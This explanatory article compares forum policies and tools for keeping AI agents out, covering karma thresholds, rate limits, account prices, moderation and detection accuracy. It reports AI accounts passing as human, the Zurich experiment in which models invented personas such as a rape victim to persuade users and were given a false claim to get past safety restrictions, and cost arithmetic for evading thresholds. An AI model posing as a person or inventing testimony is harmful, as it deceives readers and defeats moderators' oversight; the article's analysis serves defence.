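# Keeping AI agents out of human forums: community moderation compared with automated detection

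## What are forums trying to keep out, and why?

An online forum is a website where members post messages, reply to one another and usually vote on what they read. For most of forums' history, members could assume that a person had written each post, but language models have made that assumption unreliable. Some people use chatbots to write their posts. Other posts come from AI agents, which are language models running in software that lets them act on their own. On a forum, an agent can hold an account, post, reply or vote. Some agents are openly labelled, and many pass as human. Forums meant for conversation between people have responded with written rules, volunteer moderators, limits on new accounts, checks that a human is present and detection software. All of these measures can also block people.

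Suppose a member asks why a heat pump keeps icing up and gets four replies. The first, from an account with a first name and a year of chatty history, blames a loose defrost sensor. An AI agent found the question, wrote the answer and posted it without any person looking at the thread. The second reply is from a man who asked a chatbot and pasted in its answer. The third is from a heating engineer who wrote her own diagnosis and had a model tidy the grammar. The fourth is from a registered bot, an automated account that has declared itself to the site. It has a visible label and posts a link to the forum's help page on heat pumps whenever someone uses those words.

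A moderator who wants to keep the thread human can ask who operates each account or who wrote the words, and the two answers don't always match. Software operates the chatty account and the labelled bot, although a moderator may well have written the bot's stock reply. People operate the other two accounts, but a model wrote all of the man's answer and perhaps only a few commas in the engineer's. Both posted AI-assisted writing, meaning text from a person who used a model to draft, translate or edit it, so that term alone doesn't show how much the model wrote.

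### Checking accounts, judging words

Reddit chose to check accounts. The site is made up of many communities, called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who set local rules. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a sitewide policy under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, Reddit would label permitted bots, ask accounts that look automated to show that a human is present, make suspected bots easier to report, and keep removing bot accounts at the existing average of 100,000 a day. That figure includes spam bots of every kind, so it does not measure how many language-model agents are on the site.

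Huffman did not restrict AI-written text. He expects it to be part of how people communicate, whether or not it is annoying. In Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, he says the current aim is to ensure "a real, live human behind the accounts you're seeing". The man in the heat-pump thread has therefore broken no sitewide rule on AI. Moderators may still forbid what he did in their own community, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots with 'Human Verification' Requirements*.

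Some forums made rules on AI early. Lloyd and colleagues (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, found such rules in 20% of the 800 subreddits they studied, all among the most popular. Later rules can cover much more than text. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a community for open-source software, barred every project that uses AI in any way. They also barred posts in languages other than English, and Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*, quotes their reason: "We cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated." A project must now also be a year old and have several contributors. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, points out that these rules shut out human developers who work alone and people who do not speak English.

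Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, added a rule about AI use in comments in the same month as Reddit's announcement. Its guidelines now read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The moderator who posts as dang wrote in 2025 that the site had never allowed bots or generated comments, apart from its own account for hiring threads. dang was reluctant then to add this to the guidelines, because the area was still fuzzy and members were handling it well. A thread that the member usefulposter opened about the new rule drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

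Read literally, the term "AI-edited" covers the engineer as well as the man who pasted. dang explained that the phrase was meant to protect members who run a comment through ChatGPT and then get attacked for it, and that moderators would apply it with care. People separately dispute whether it helps or harms those writing in a second language. The rule covers only comments, and in July 2026 dang wrote that the site had no such rule yet for the articles members link to, though readers mostly discount the ones that sound generated.

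LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, also judges the text itself but allows more use of models. Its moderators announced their current policy in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Text that a model wrote or substantially edited must go in a block labeled with the model's name, while light editing, code and help with research need no label. The site's 2025 policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, even let an agent type and submit a post if it worked with a human collaborator. On the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, software scans every post and labels it by how much of it a model seems to have written. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) presents this as a compromise between banning such text and letting users' votes decide.

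Reddit's choice to focus on accounts has a practical advantage. Ordinary text rarely reveals whether a person, a model, or both wrote it, according to a Lawfare discussion of chatbots and free speech. An account leaves other traces, such as how fast it writes. But policing accounts is a narrower goal, and whether it is enough depends on why a forum's members object to machines.

### Reasons for exclusion

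One reason to keep out AI-written posts is that readers rely on a post as testimony. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that the source of a text matters even when two people publish identical words, because what a reader does next depends on what produced them. Someone who asserts a thing in public risks some reputation on it, and over time others learn what that person is reliable about. Readers can ask for an example, or for the alternatives the author considered and dropped. When three people repeat an accusation, readers can check whether all three heard it from the same source. Readers can't rely on these checks when a model's text is posted under a human name, because the person who posted it may not know why it makes a claim so confidently.

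LessWrong's moderators adopted the argument without TsviBT's premise that there is no mind behind a model's text. Their announcement relies on the weaker premise that someone or something other than the named author produced the text, which is enough to mislead readers about what the author believes. One moderator, who partly disagreed, cared more about another implied promise, that whoever posts a statement vouches that it is worth reading.

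Even people who accept all this have found it hard to decide what counts as a person's own writing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He read the policy as requiring him to label several of his popular posts as machine output. Moderators told him the posts were fine because their detector scored them at zero and he could vouch for every claim. But they were unwilling to let authors in general judge this for themselves, because they had seen even highly rated members misjudge how fully they endorsed what a model had written.

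Forums also want to protect readers' time. Writing used to take more effort than reading, so a long post was some evidence that its author thought the subject worth an hour. Tremlett and Francis describe seeing many posts that have the form of good work but, on closer reading, contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas padded with repetition. Readers have to spend time on such a post before they can tell.

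Forums also try to keep out manipulation. On r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly had language models take part. The Washington Post (2025) reported about 1,700 comments from 34 accounts. Reddit learned of the experiment only afterwards, and its legal chief, Ben Lee, calls it morally and legally wrong in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Willison (2025), a software developer, abhorred the idea that a personal story invented by a bot might have shifted his own views. He also noted that because the models were free to make up life histories, the experiment may have shown only that debaters who lie, whether people or machines, do better than those who don't.

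Marketers have a steadier motive than researchers. Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), because people regard it as a place for unfiltered opinion. If someone plants praise for a product there, a chatbot may repeat it as if it were public opinion. Reddit also removes nearly 2 million fake votes each day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many accounts so as to count as many people, and agents make it easier to keep each account's persona consistent.

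This kind of manipulation is a problem with accounts, and a ban on generated text doesn't affect votes, which contain no text. Checking that a human holds the account leaves a different problem, because that person can still post generated text to readers who wanted the person's own thoughts. Reddit's policy fits the worry about fake people, and Hacker News's rule fits the worry about whether people are posting their own thoughts.

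### The case for judging content

Plenty of forum members don't think forums should keep AI writing out at all. The Hacker News comment *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* makes their usual case, which is that dismissing a sound argument because a model helped to make it means judging it by its source, and that people already post with the help of search engines, spell-checkers and friends. Among the replies to Tremlett and Francis, Dawn Drescher compares a model to a junior researcher who writes up a busy senior researcher's spoken ideas, which few people think needs a warning label. Huffman leans the same way, noting that slop existed before AI slop and that Reddit's voting and moderators have always had to deal with it.

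Brad West, in the same EA Forum discussion, makes the strongest objection to rules about wording. They allow a post by someone who accepts a model's bad research unchecked and retypes the conclusions by hand, but forbid one by someone who checks every claim and revises the phrasing with a model ten times. Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, would instead let anyone post a model's output as a specimen if they label it as one, and otherwise require a human to first improve it enough to make it worth reading.

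Nick Laing replied to West that votes can separate good research from bad but don't show whose words he is reading, which he thinks he has a right to know. He comes to a forum partly for the ideas and partly for the company. He said that he and West were close to disagreeing on first principles.

### A correct answer from an agent

Suppose the agent in the heat-pump thread was right. The member opens the unit, finds the sensor loose, pushes it back, and the ice melts. Anyone who judges posts by their content would keep the answer, and deleting it would clearly be a loss to this member and to everyone who later searches for the same fault. Testimony adds little here because the member could check the claim by opening the unit.

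Many of the questions people ask on forums have answers they can't easily test. A member who asks whether a slow refrigerant leak can safely wait until spring has no easy way to test the answer, and has to go by who is answering. Advice to judge an answer by its content doesn't help here, because the member came to the forum without the knowledge to judge it. The advice also fails if an agent describes a correct repair but adds that it had the same trouble last winter, since that claim is false and nothing on the page shows it.

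The testimony argument is also harder to apply to this case. TsviBT wrote that a model's text is not open to inquiry, and that describes the man with the pasted answer rather well. In the July thread on Hacker News, one member replying to dang reported that people who generate a project with AI tend to shrug when someone asks a deeper question about it. But an agent that keeps its account and a record of the thread can explain why it suspected the sensor and not the fan, and it can return to correct itself. Over a year, readers could learn how often it is right. TsviBT's fallback is that the text is not *your* testimony even if models do have minds, which applies to people who post a model's words as their own but has much less force against an agent that answers under its own label.

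So for a single answer that is checkable and openly labelled, the people who would judge it by its content have the stronger argument. But moderators usually have to decide about a stream of posts, and somebody has to read each one to learn whether it is good. An undeclared agent that gives correct advice about heat pumps one day can also vote for a brand the next. The member who asked could also have gone directly to a chatbot, and may have chosen the forum because they wanted to hear from a person who had owned the same machine.

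### The tools, and how to count their mistakes

Forums have several tools for keeping out unwanted accounts and posts. Karma is a running score of the votes other members have given an account's posts. A karma threshold is the minimum score an account needs before it may post freely, often combined with a minimum account age. A rate limit caps how many posts or other actions an account may make in a given time. A flag is a member's report that a post or account may break the rules, which volunteer moderators then review. A classifier is a program that scores text or account behaviour by how likely it is to come from a machine. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person, or in its strict form to only one person, without revealing who. Self-identification means an agent or its operator openly states that the account or text is automated.

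A false positive is a human, or a human's post, that one of these tools wrongly treats as an agent or as machine-written. Whether a flag is a false positive depends on the forum's rule. Flagging the man's pasted answer as generated would be correct on Hacker News, but if Reddit restricted his account as a bot on the same evidence, that would be a false positive, because a person runs the account. The false-positive rate is the share of all human items that the tool wrongly flags. These tools have very little evidence about lurkers, members who read regularly but rarely or never post.

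The base rate is the share of all posts or accounts that come from agents or, where a forum's rule is about AI-written text, from models. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites estimates that around 5% of content on Reddit and as much as 40% on LinkedIn is AI-generated, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference. Gilbert studies online communities and moderates one, the history forum AskHistorians. The Reddit estimate includes AI-generated text that people paste in, so it doesn't measure the share of accounts that agents run.

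Precision is the share of flagged items that a tool flagged correctly, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of all posts that models wrote. If models wrote 5% of 10,000 posts, a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of machine posts and wrongly flags 1% of human posts would flag 450 machine posts and 95 human ones, a precision of about 83%. If models wrote only 0.5% of the posts, the same classifier would catch 45 machine posts and still flag about 100 human ones, so people would have written more than two-thirds of the flagged posts.

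## Can karma thresholds and rate limits stop agents?

Forums were restricting unknown accounts, mainly because of spam, long before language models existed. The usual method is to limit what an account can do until other members have voted for its posts, so nobody has to decide whether a machine wrote them. Whether this keeps agents out depends on how easily an agent can collect votes and its operator can start again with a new account.

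### How votes become permission

On Reddit, votes on a member's comments raise or lower the account's karma. The moderators of each subreddit can write rules for AutoModerator, a program that checks every new post and its author. A typical rule applies to authors with less than, say, 100 karma or an account younger than 30 days. AutoModerator either holds their posts until a moderator approves them or removes them outright. Moderators often keep the exact numbers secret so that spammers can't aim for them. Many subreddits have relied on these karma thresholds for years, but Reddit plans to replace them.

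Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, lets new accounts ask and answer questions immediately but requires them to earn points before they can do more. Each vote for an answer earns its author ten points. On the network's long-standing scale, a member needs 15 points to vote for a post, 50 to comment on other people's posts and 2,000 to edit them without review. A new agent could therefore answer questions but not vote, so a group of new accounts couldn't promote one another until somebody else had voted for them. This gives the scoring system only weak protection, because two votes for a single answer are enough to pass 15 points.

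Discourse, software that runs many independent forums, sorts members into five trust levels, from 0 to 4. Under the default settings, an account reaches level 1 by opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes on them. Level 2 requires visits on 15 different days, more reading, a few replies, and at least one "like" given and one received. Accounts at level 0 may include only a couple of links in a post, and a rate limit caps how many topics and replies they can write on their first day. Because Discourse gives credit for reading, a lurker can rise a level without writing anything, but software can also earn that credit by opening pages.

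These systems measure approval or how often an account visits, but none checks who operates the account. The chatty account that blamed the defrost sensor in the heat-pump thread would pass all three, because correct and friendly answers earn votes.

### Members who answer for newcomers

Some forums require a member to vouch for each newcomer. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, admits people only by invitation and publishes a tree of who invited whom. If an account belongs to a spammer, moderators can use the tree to find the member who invited it and everyone it invited. Members who invite spammers can lose the right to invite anyone, so a new account puts its inviter's standing at risk, unlike an account opened with an email address.

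arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them, has moved in the same direction. Since 21 January 2026, according to Jones (2026), a first-time poster has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He described the rule's main purpose as discouraging "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. An endorser who knows a newcomer's work can tell a careful student from a careless one, but a careful student who knows nobody in the field has no one to ask.

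Vouching also weakens once an operator has one account inside, because that account can invite others. If the invitation tree is public, anyone can at least see that those accounts all descend from a single member.

### One operator, many accounts

John Douceur of Microsoft described the general problem in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He considered a network of computers that know one another only through messages, with no central body to issue identities. If every identity has to prove that it commands some minimum amount of a resource, such as computing power, an attacker with ten times the minimum can pass as ten identities. The attacker is limited to ten only if the network tests all the identities at the same moment. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for every test and create any number of identities.

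Douceur found a similar weakness in vouching. If a network accepts anyone whom five accepted identities recommend, an attacker who controls five such identities can admit any number of others.

A karma threshold tests a resource, the effort of writing comments that people like. Because forums test accounts one after another and accounts keep their karma, an operator can put this week's effort into one account and next week's into another. Douceur allowed that a trusted central authority could prevent this attack, and forums have a central body in the site's owner. But most owners don't know who their members are, and a credential that ties each account to one person is a different tool from karma.

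Rate limits have the same weakness, because a forum applies them to each account separately. The number of posts an operator can make is roughly:

posts per day = (budget ÷ cost per account) × limit per account

If a forum halves its rate limit, an operator's output halves, but the operator can restore it by buying twice as many accounts. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on the price of an account.

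### What an account costs

Researchers have measured part of that price. Most platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who registers, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to a number for long enough to receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of these vendors' prices, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues built the index and analyzed a year of its prices in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

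The averages for the year to July 2025 differ greatly between countries. The last two columns below apply the formula to a budget of $100 and a limit of ten posts per account per day.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Accounts for $100 | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | 384 | 3,840 |
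| Australia | $3.24 | 30 | 300 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 | 200 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high account prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Public policy can therefore greatly raise the cost of an account. But an operator can buy accounts from another country. Roozenbeek points out that someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about American elections without most readers noticing. Japan's high prices therefore protect a forum only if it requires Japanese phone numbers.

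These figures make fake accounts look somewhat cheaper than they are, because some purchased verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per opened account. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) notes that even a verified account can later be banned. Roozenbeek still called the costs "absolutely trivial".

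A verified account still has no age or karma. Accounts that are ready to use cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account sellers, lists one seller asking between $2.10 and $40 per account across 11 platforms, including Reddit. At those prices, $100 would buy between two and 47 accounts. The survey also found a seller advertising "aged" accounts and reputation services, so buyers evidently pay for the history that forums demand.

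### A threshold of 100 karma

An operator who doesn't want to buy an account with history can have an agent build one. If a subreddit requires 100 karma and a comment earns 2 karma on average, a new account needs 50 comments. An agent that posts ten comments a day reaches the threshold in five days, while a person who comments once a week takes 50 weeks, 70 times as long. Raising the threshold to 200 karma doubles both delays, to ten days for the agent and almost two years for the person, so the ratio stays the same.

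If a rate limit allows new accounts only two comments a day, the agent needs 25 days instead of five to reach the threshold, while the weekly commenter is unaffected. A forum that wants to slow agents without further burdening infrequent posters therefore has a reason to lower the rate limit before raising the threshold.

Neither rule prevents an operator from preparing hundreds of accounts at once, but the threshold makes each one cost more. If a model writes each comment for one cent, the 50 comments add 50 cents to the 26-cent American verification, so $100 buys 131 accounts instead of 384. After the five-day wait, those accounts can make 1,310 posts a day, about a third of what the same money would buy without the threshold.

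An account costs far more to build if a person has to check each comment before it goes out. At two minutes a comment and $15 an hour, the checking alone costs $25 per account, and $100 buys only three accounts. In this example, the person's time makes up nearly all the cost of building a reputation, and an agent can post without that checking.

All this assumes that readers will vote for what a model writes. A field experiment on Reddit provides some evidence on that.

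### The University of Zurich experiment

The secret experiment on r/changemyview ran from November 2024 to March 2025. A person who posts an opinion there can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, so deltas are a visible measure of persuasion. The research team describes its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

The team's software picked new posts that someone could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023. It then assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised treatment, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models used those guesses to write the reply. In the "community aligned" treatment, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o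 that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. A model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner. A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content. The accounts were therefore not fully independent agents, and running them required some of the human attention included in the calculation above.

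#### Karma, bans and detection

The accounts collected more than 10,000 comment karma. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they posted 1,783 comments, an average of between five and six karma per comment. At that rate an account would pass a 100-karma threshold after about 18 comments, so the 2 karma per comment assumed above was cautious.

A rate limit would hardly have affected these accounts either. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team told Reddit users it had tried to launch 34 accounts and ended up with 13. Ho also gives an average of 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total for all the accounts, because 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. Each account therefore wrote roughly one comment a day, an ordinary pace for a keen human member. The whole subreddit averaged 7,000 posts a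 day.

According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. That covers only what members wrote in public, not flags or private messages to moderators, so some readers may have had doubts they didn't voice in the threads.

Within two weeks, shadow bans had hidden the other 21 accounts' posts from the rest of the community. Ho does not report what triggered the bans, so they can't be credited to any particular tool. But they raised the team's costs, since it had to open 34 accounts to keep 13, or about 2.6 for each one that lasted. At American verification prices, that adds around 40 cents per surviving account. The 13 survivors went on to gather karma for months.

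#### The disputed comparison with humans

According to the abstract, the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with a human baseline of just under 3%. The personalised treatment also did better than 99% of individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of experts, who had each earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

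The team's counting method favored the human commenters in one respect. The team included only their direct replies to the original post, which have to challenge the poster's view, and credited a reply with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. It also reports that the results held after it adjusted for how quickly the models replied.

But the percentages come from fewer than half of the posts the accounts commented on. The team discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, or about 160 for each of the three treatments. The uncertainty ranges for the personalised and generic treatments overlap almost completely, so the experiment can't show that profiling people made the comments more persuasive. The researchers later counted 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That is well above the human baseline but less than half the best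 figure in the abstract.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, criticises the study's design more broadly. It argues that the study lacked controls for bots, trolls, deleted posts and the workings of the delta system. It adds that the models may sometimes have been persuading other models, because Reddit already carries so much AI-generated text.

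Willison raised the more basic objection that invented life stories may account for the models' success. He reproduces part of a prompt that Raphael Wimmer found among the study's documents. Under that prompt, the models were not to lie about facts and real events, but they were "allowed to make up a persona" and to share past experiences. In an argument about immigration, one account invented a Hispanic wife, her parents' move from El Salvador and her relatives' voting habits.

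That dispute matters much less for judging karma thresholds, because anyone running agents on a forum can let them lie too, and the votes they get by lying unlock the same permissions as any other votes.

#### The ethical objections

The subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI-generated comments, and its moderators told members they would have refused if the team had asked. The invented personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Gilbert, the researcher who moderates AskHistorians, worried about the community and asked whether it can still serve its purpose if members can't trust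 that they are talking to people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that people behave differently when they know about an experiment, so earlier work with paid and informed volunteers couldn't show how persuasion works in ordinary life. They also said the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The moderators answered that others had already studied AI persuasion extensively without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. OpenAI, for example, had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions.

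The researchers are right that they couldn't tell readers about the experiment and still measure how unaware readers react. But that doesn't explain why they never approached the moderators, who could have judged the request on the community's behalf, or why they needed the trauma stories, since a model can argue without claiming to have survived a rape. According to Pursuit, the team also prompted the models with a false claim about the users taking part, to get past their safety restrictions.

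The university's ethics committee had advised that participants should know as much as possible and that the team should fully comply with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the study, the university formally warned the principal investigator, although it told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee plans stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such a study starts.

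### Digg's shutdown

The Zurich accounts were a handful among thousands of human members. By contrast, Digg, a site launched in 2004 where people submit links and vote on them, had few established members and a great many bots when it relaunched in January 2026. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reported that it went offline two months later.

As soon as Digg opened its public test version, marketers noticed that links from the site still had some value in Google's rankings, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of them and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "None of it was enough." He said that once the company could no longer trust the votes and comments, it had lost the foundation of a community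 site.

Reputation systems are hardest to run on a new site. Karma is meaningful only if most voters are real members who read what they vote on. A few hundred fake votes have little effect on an established forum, where regular members cast many more, but on a new one they may decide what reaches the front page. A karma threshold doesn't help much at that stage, because a high one stops nearly all humans from posting and agents can soon pass a low one by voting for one another. Bans are weak, as the formula shows. On a site that verifies accounts by text message, an operator could replace 10,000 banned accounts for about $2,600 at the American price.

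Mezzell's statement is good evidence that the bots were numerous and that Digg couldn't remove them quickly enough, but weaker evidence about why the site failed. It doesn't estimate the share of accounts that were automated, distinguish language-model agents from simple scripts, or describe what new accounts had to do before they could vote. Mezzell also gives a second cause for the failure, people's unwillingness to leave the communities they already had elsewhere. A site that struggles to attract people will have a higher proportion of bots, so the two problems would have made each other worse.

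### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv isn't a conversation forum, but it also depends on volunteer moderators. On 1 October 2026 it introduced an unusually strict rate limit of two submissions per person per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains the reasoning on arXiv's behalf. There used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

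Submissions to arXiv then rose again, reaching a record 42,152 in October according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 4% more than in September.

A rise in total submissions doesn't mean the cap failed, because the cap restricts only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. Suppose 1,000 of 40,000 papers were above the limit, and the cap stopped all of them. If the remaining 39,000 increased by 5%, the total would still rise to 40,950, even though the cap had worked as intended.

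No one knows how many papers would have been submitted in October without the cap, either. Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have had about 41,500. The actual figure was slightly higher, but term dates and conference deadlines also shift submissions between months, and one month of data isn't enough to separate those effects from the cap's.

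arXiv was also mainly trying to protect its moderators' time. In Avasthi (2026), an essay against the cap that its author drafted with Claude, arXiv's advisory council chair Thomas Dietterich is cited as blaming a relatively small share of authors. They send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. To judge the cap, one would need to know whether those authors now submit less and whether the number of support tickets has fallen.

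The design has a weakness, though, because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy and academic publishing, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. Avasthi adds that a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for sale, can do the same. The same formula applies, with submitters in place of accounts. arXiv can resist this better than most forums, because a first-time submitter needs an endorsement and so can't be created for 26 cents.

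Avasthi mainly objects that the cap restricts the wrong people. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years' work has to hold one back, and so does a student who wants to post several thesis chapters at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so one doubtful decision by a moderator can use up half an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to process papers faster if they come with their data, code and a history of how the work was done, since these materials are hard to fake in bulk. But arXiv would have to build systems to check them, and its moderators needed relief in October.

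### What the gates still do

Karma thresholds still work well against low-effort spam. The crudest scripts post the same link everywhere, earn no votes and never get past the threshold. More capable spammers can get past it, but they have to spend more. If moderators ban each account after a single advertisement, that advertisement costs 26 cents without a threshold and 76 cents with one, using the earlier figures, and the spammer also has to wait five days. That makes some links not worth posting.

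The threshold also forces an account to build a record that others can judge. A reader who saw only the comment about the Salvadoran in-laws could not check it. A moderator with fifty comments to look through may find that the same account has told two incompatible life stories, or that it recommends the same brand of heat pump in every thread. This has a drawback for a forum that objects to machine-written conversation in itself, because its members have to read fifty of an agent's comments to get that record.

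Finally, a threshold makes a banned account harder to replace. Any replacement needs another verification, but one with 100 karma also takes fifty comments and at least five days, which matters to a marketer who hopes to use the account for years. How much a forum gains from this depends on how soon its moderators act. An agent banned on its first day of free posting has written fifty comments that readers liked in order to publish ten that they may not like, while one that goes unnoticed for a year has published 3,650.

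## How well do members and moderators spot agents?

Moderators cannot read everything on a busy forum, so how soon they act depends largely on how soon members flag accounts they suspect of being agents. A moderator then has to decide whether the suspicion is right.

### From a report to a decision

On Reddit, a member who suspects the chatty account in the heat-pump thread can report its comment by opening the menu under it and picking a reason. The report goes to the subreddit's moderation queue, which also contains posts that AutoModerator or Reddit's own spam filter has held back. The moderator sees the comment, its author and the number of reports, and can approve the comment, remove it or mark it as spam.

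Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about how they use the moderation queue in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*. Simple cases go quickly, and one moderator clears up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. Suspected agents take longer to review because their comments often look fine. More than 84% of the moderators at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the thread, the author's history or the team's past decisions. About 58% ask fellow moderators for advice.

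Moderators disagree about what to read first. Some start with members' reports, because a person thought each one worth sending. Others start with the posts software has held back, because nobody outside the team can see them and a legitimate newcomer may be waiting. When there is a backlog, starting with reports keeps more innocent people waiting, while starting with held posts gives agents more time to post. Teams also duplicate work, and nearly three-quarters of the moderators had at some point found a colleague handling the same item.

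These percentages are rough because moderators chose whether to answer and the researchers stopped early. They stopped in late April 2025, after contacting 1,400 of 1,646 eligible subreddits, when the University of Zurich experiment made Reddit's communities wary of researchers. Earlier, Reddit's spam filter had shadow-banned the new account they used to send invitations, so they switched to one more than two years old.

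### Evidence beyond the text

An account's history can help settle a case when a single comment isn't enough. Suppose a commenter claims to have had the same heat-pump defrost fault last winter, but wrote in another subreddit in January that their flat has a gas boiler. A moderator who reads both comments has good reason to doubt the account. A detector that scores only the text of the heat-pump comment would miss the contradiction.

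For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd and colleagues asked 15 moderators in the summer of 2023 what makes them suspect that a post is AI-generated. Together, the moderators oversaw more than 100 subreddits. Twelve looked for telltale wording. Six checked the account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four compared the post with the community's usual style, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, an art forum, pointed out that nobody is suddenly going to discover an unknown 16th-century French academic painter, so a post about one looks suspicious.

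Moderators can also ask users whether they used AI. One r/changemyview moderator said the team doesn't fully trust detection tools and added, "We always try to talk to the user." In the heat-pump thread, the man with the pasted answer might admit it, and the engineer could explain that a model only fixed her grammar. Asking is less useful with an agent, which can write a plausible reply, and silence proves little because plenty of people ignore messages. A reply helps most when the moderator can compare it with something, such as the account's earlier posts.

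The interviews don't show how often moderators are right. Moderators know which posts they removed, but they rarely find out which of those a person wrote, and they can't count the agents they never suspected. Even so, most of the moderators interviewed were confident in their methods. A moderator of r/news was more doubtful, saying that the team removes the obvious cases but "there has to be a lot that we're missing". The Zurich accounts were later active on r/changemyview for months without anyone publicly voicing suspicion, which suggests that the doubt was justified.

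### Who recognises a model's prose?

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how accurately readers could identify machine-written articles. They collected articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write a counterpart to each under the same headline. Nine readers, who weren't told which articles were which, judged a first batch of 30 human and 30 machine articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is little better than guessing. The five who often wrote or edited with models caught 93% and mislabelled only about 4% of the human articles.

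The five frequent users then judged four more batches, including articles that the researchers had altered to hide their origin. Their majority vote was correct for 299 of 300 articles and never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. The table below applies these rates to a forum with 10,000 posts, of which models wrote 5%.

| Who judges every post | Machine posts caught, of 500 | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 9,500 | Precision |
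|---|---|---|---|
| One person who rarely writes with models | 284 | 4,912 | 5% |
| One frequent user | 464 | 380 | 55% |
| Majority of five frequent users | 497 | 0 | 100% |

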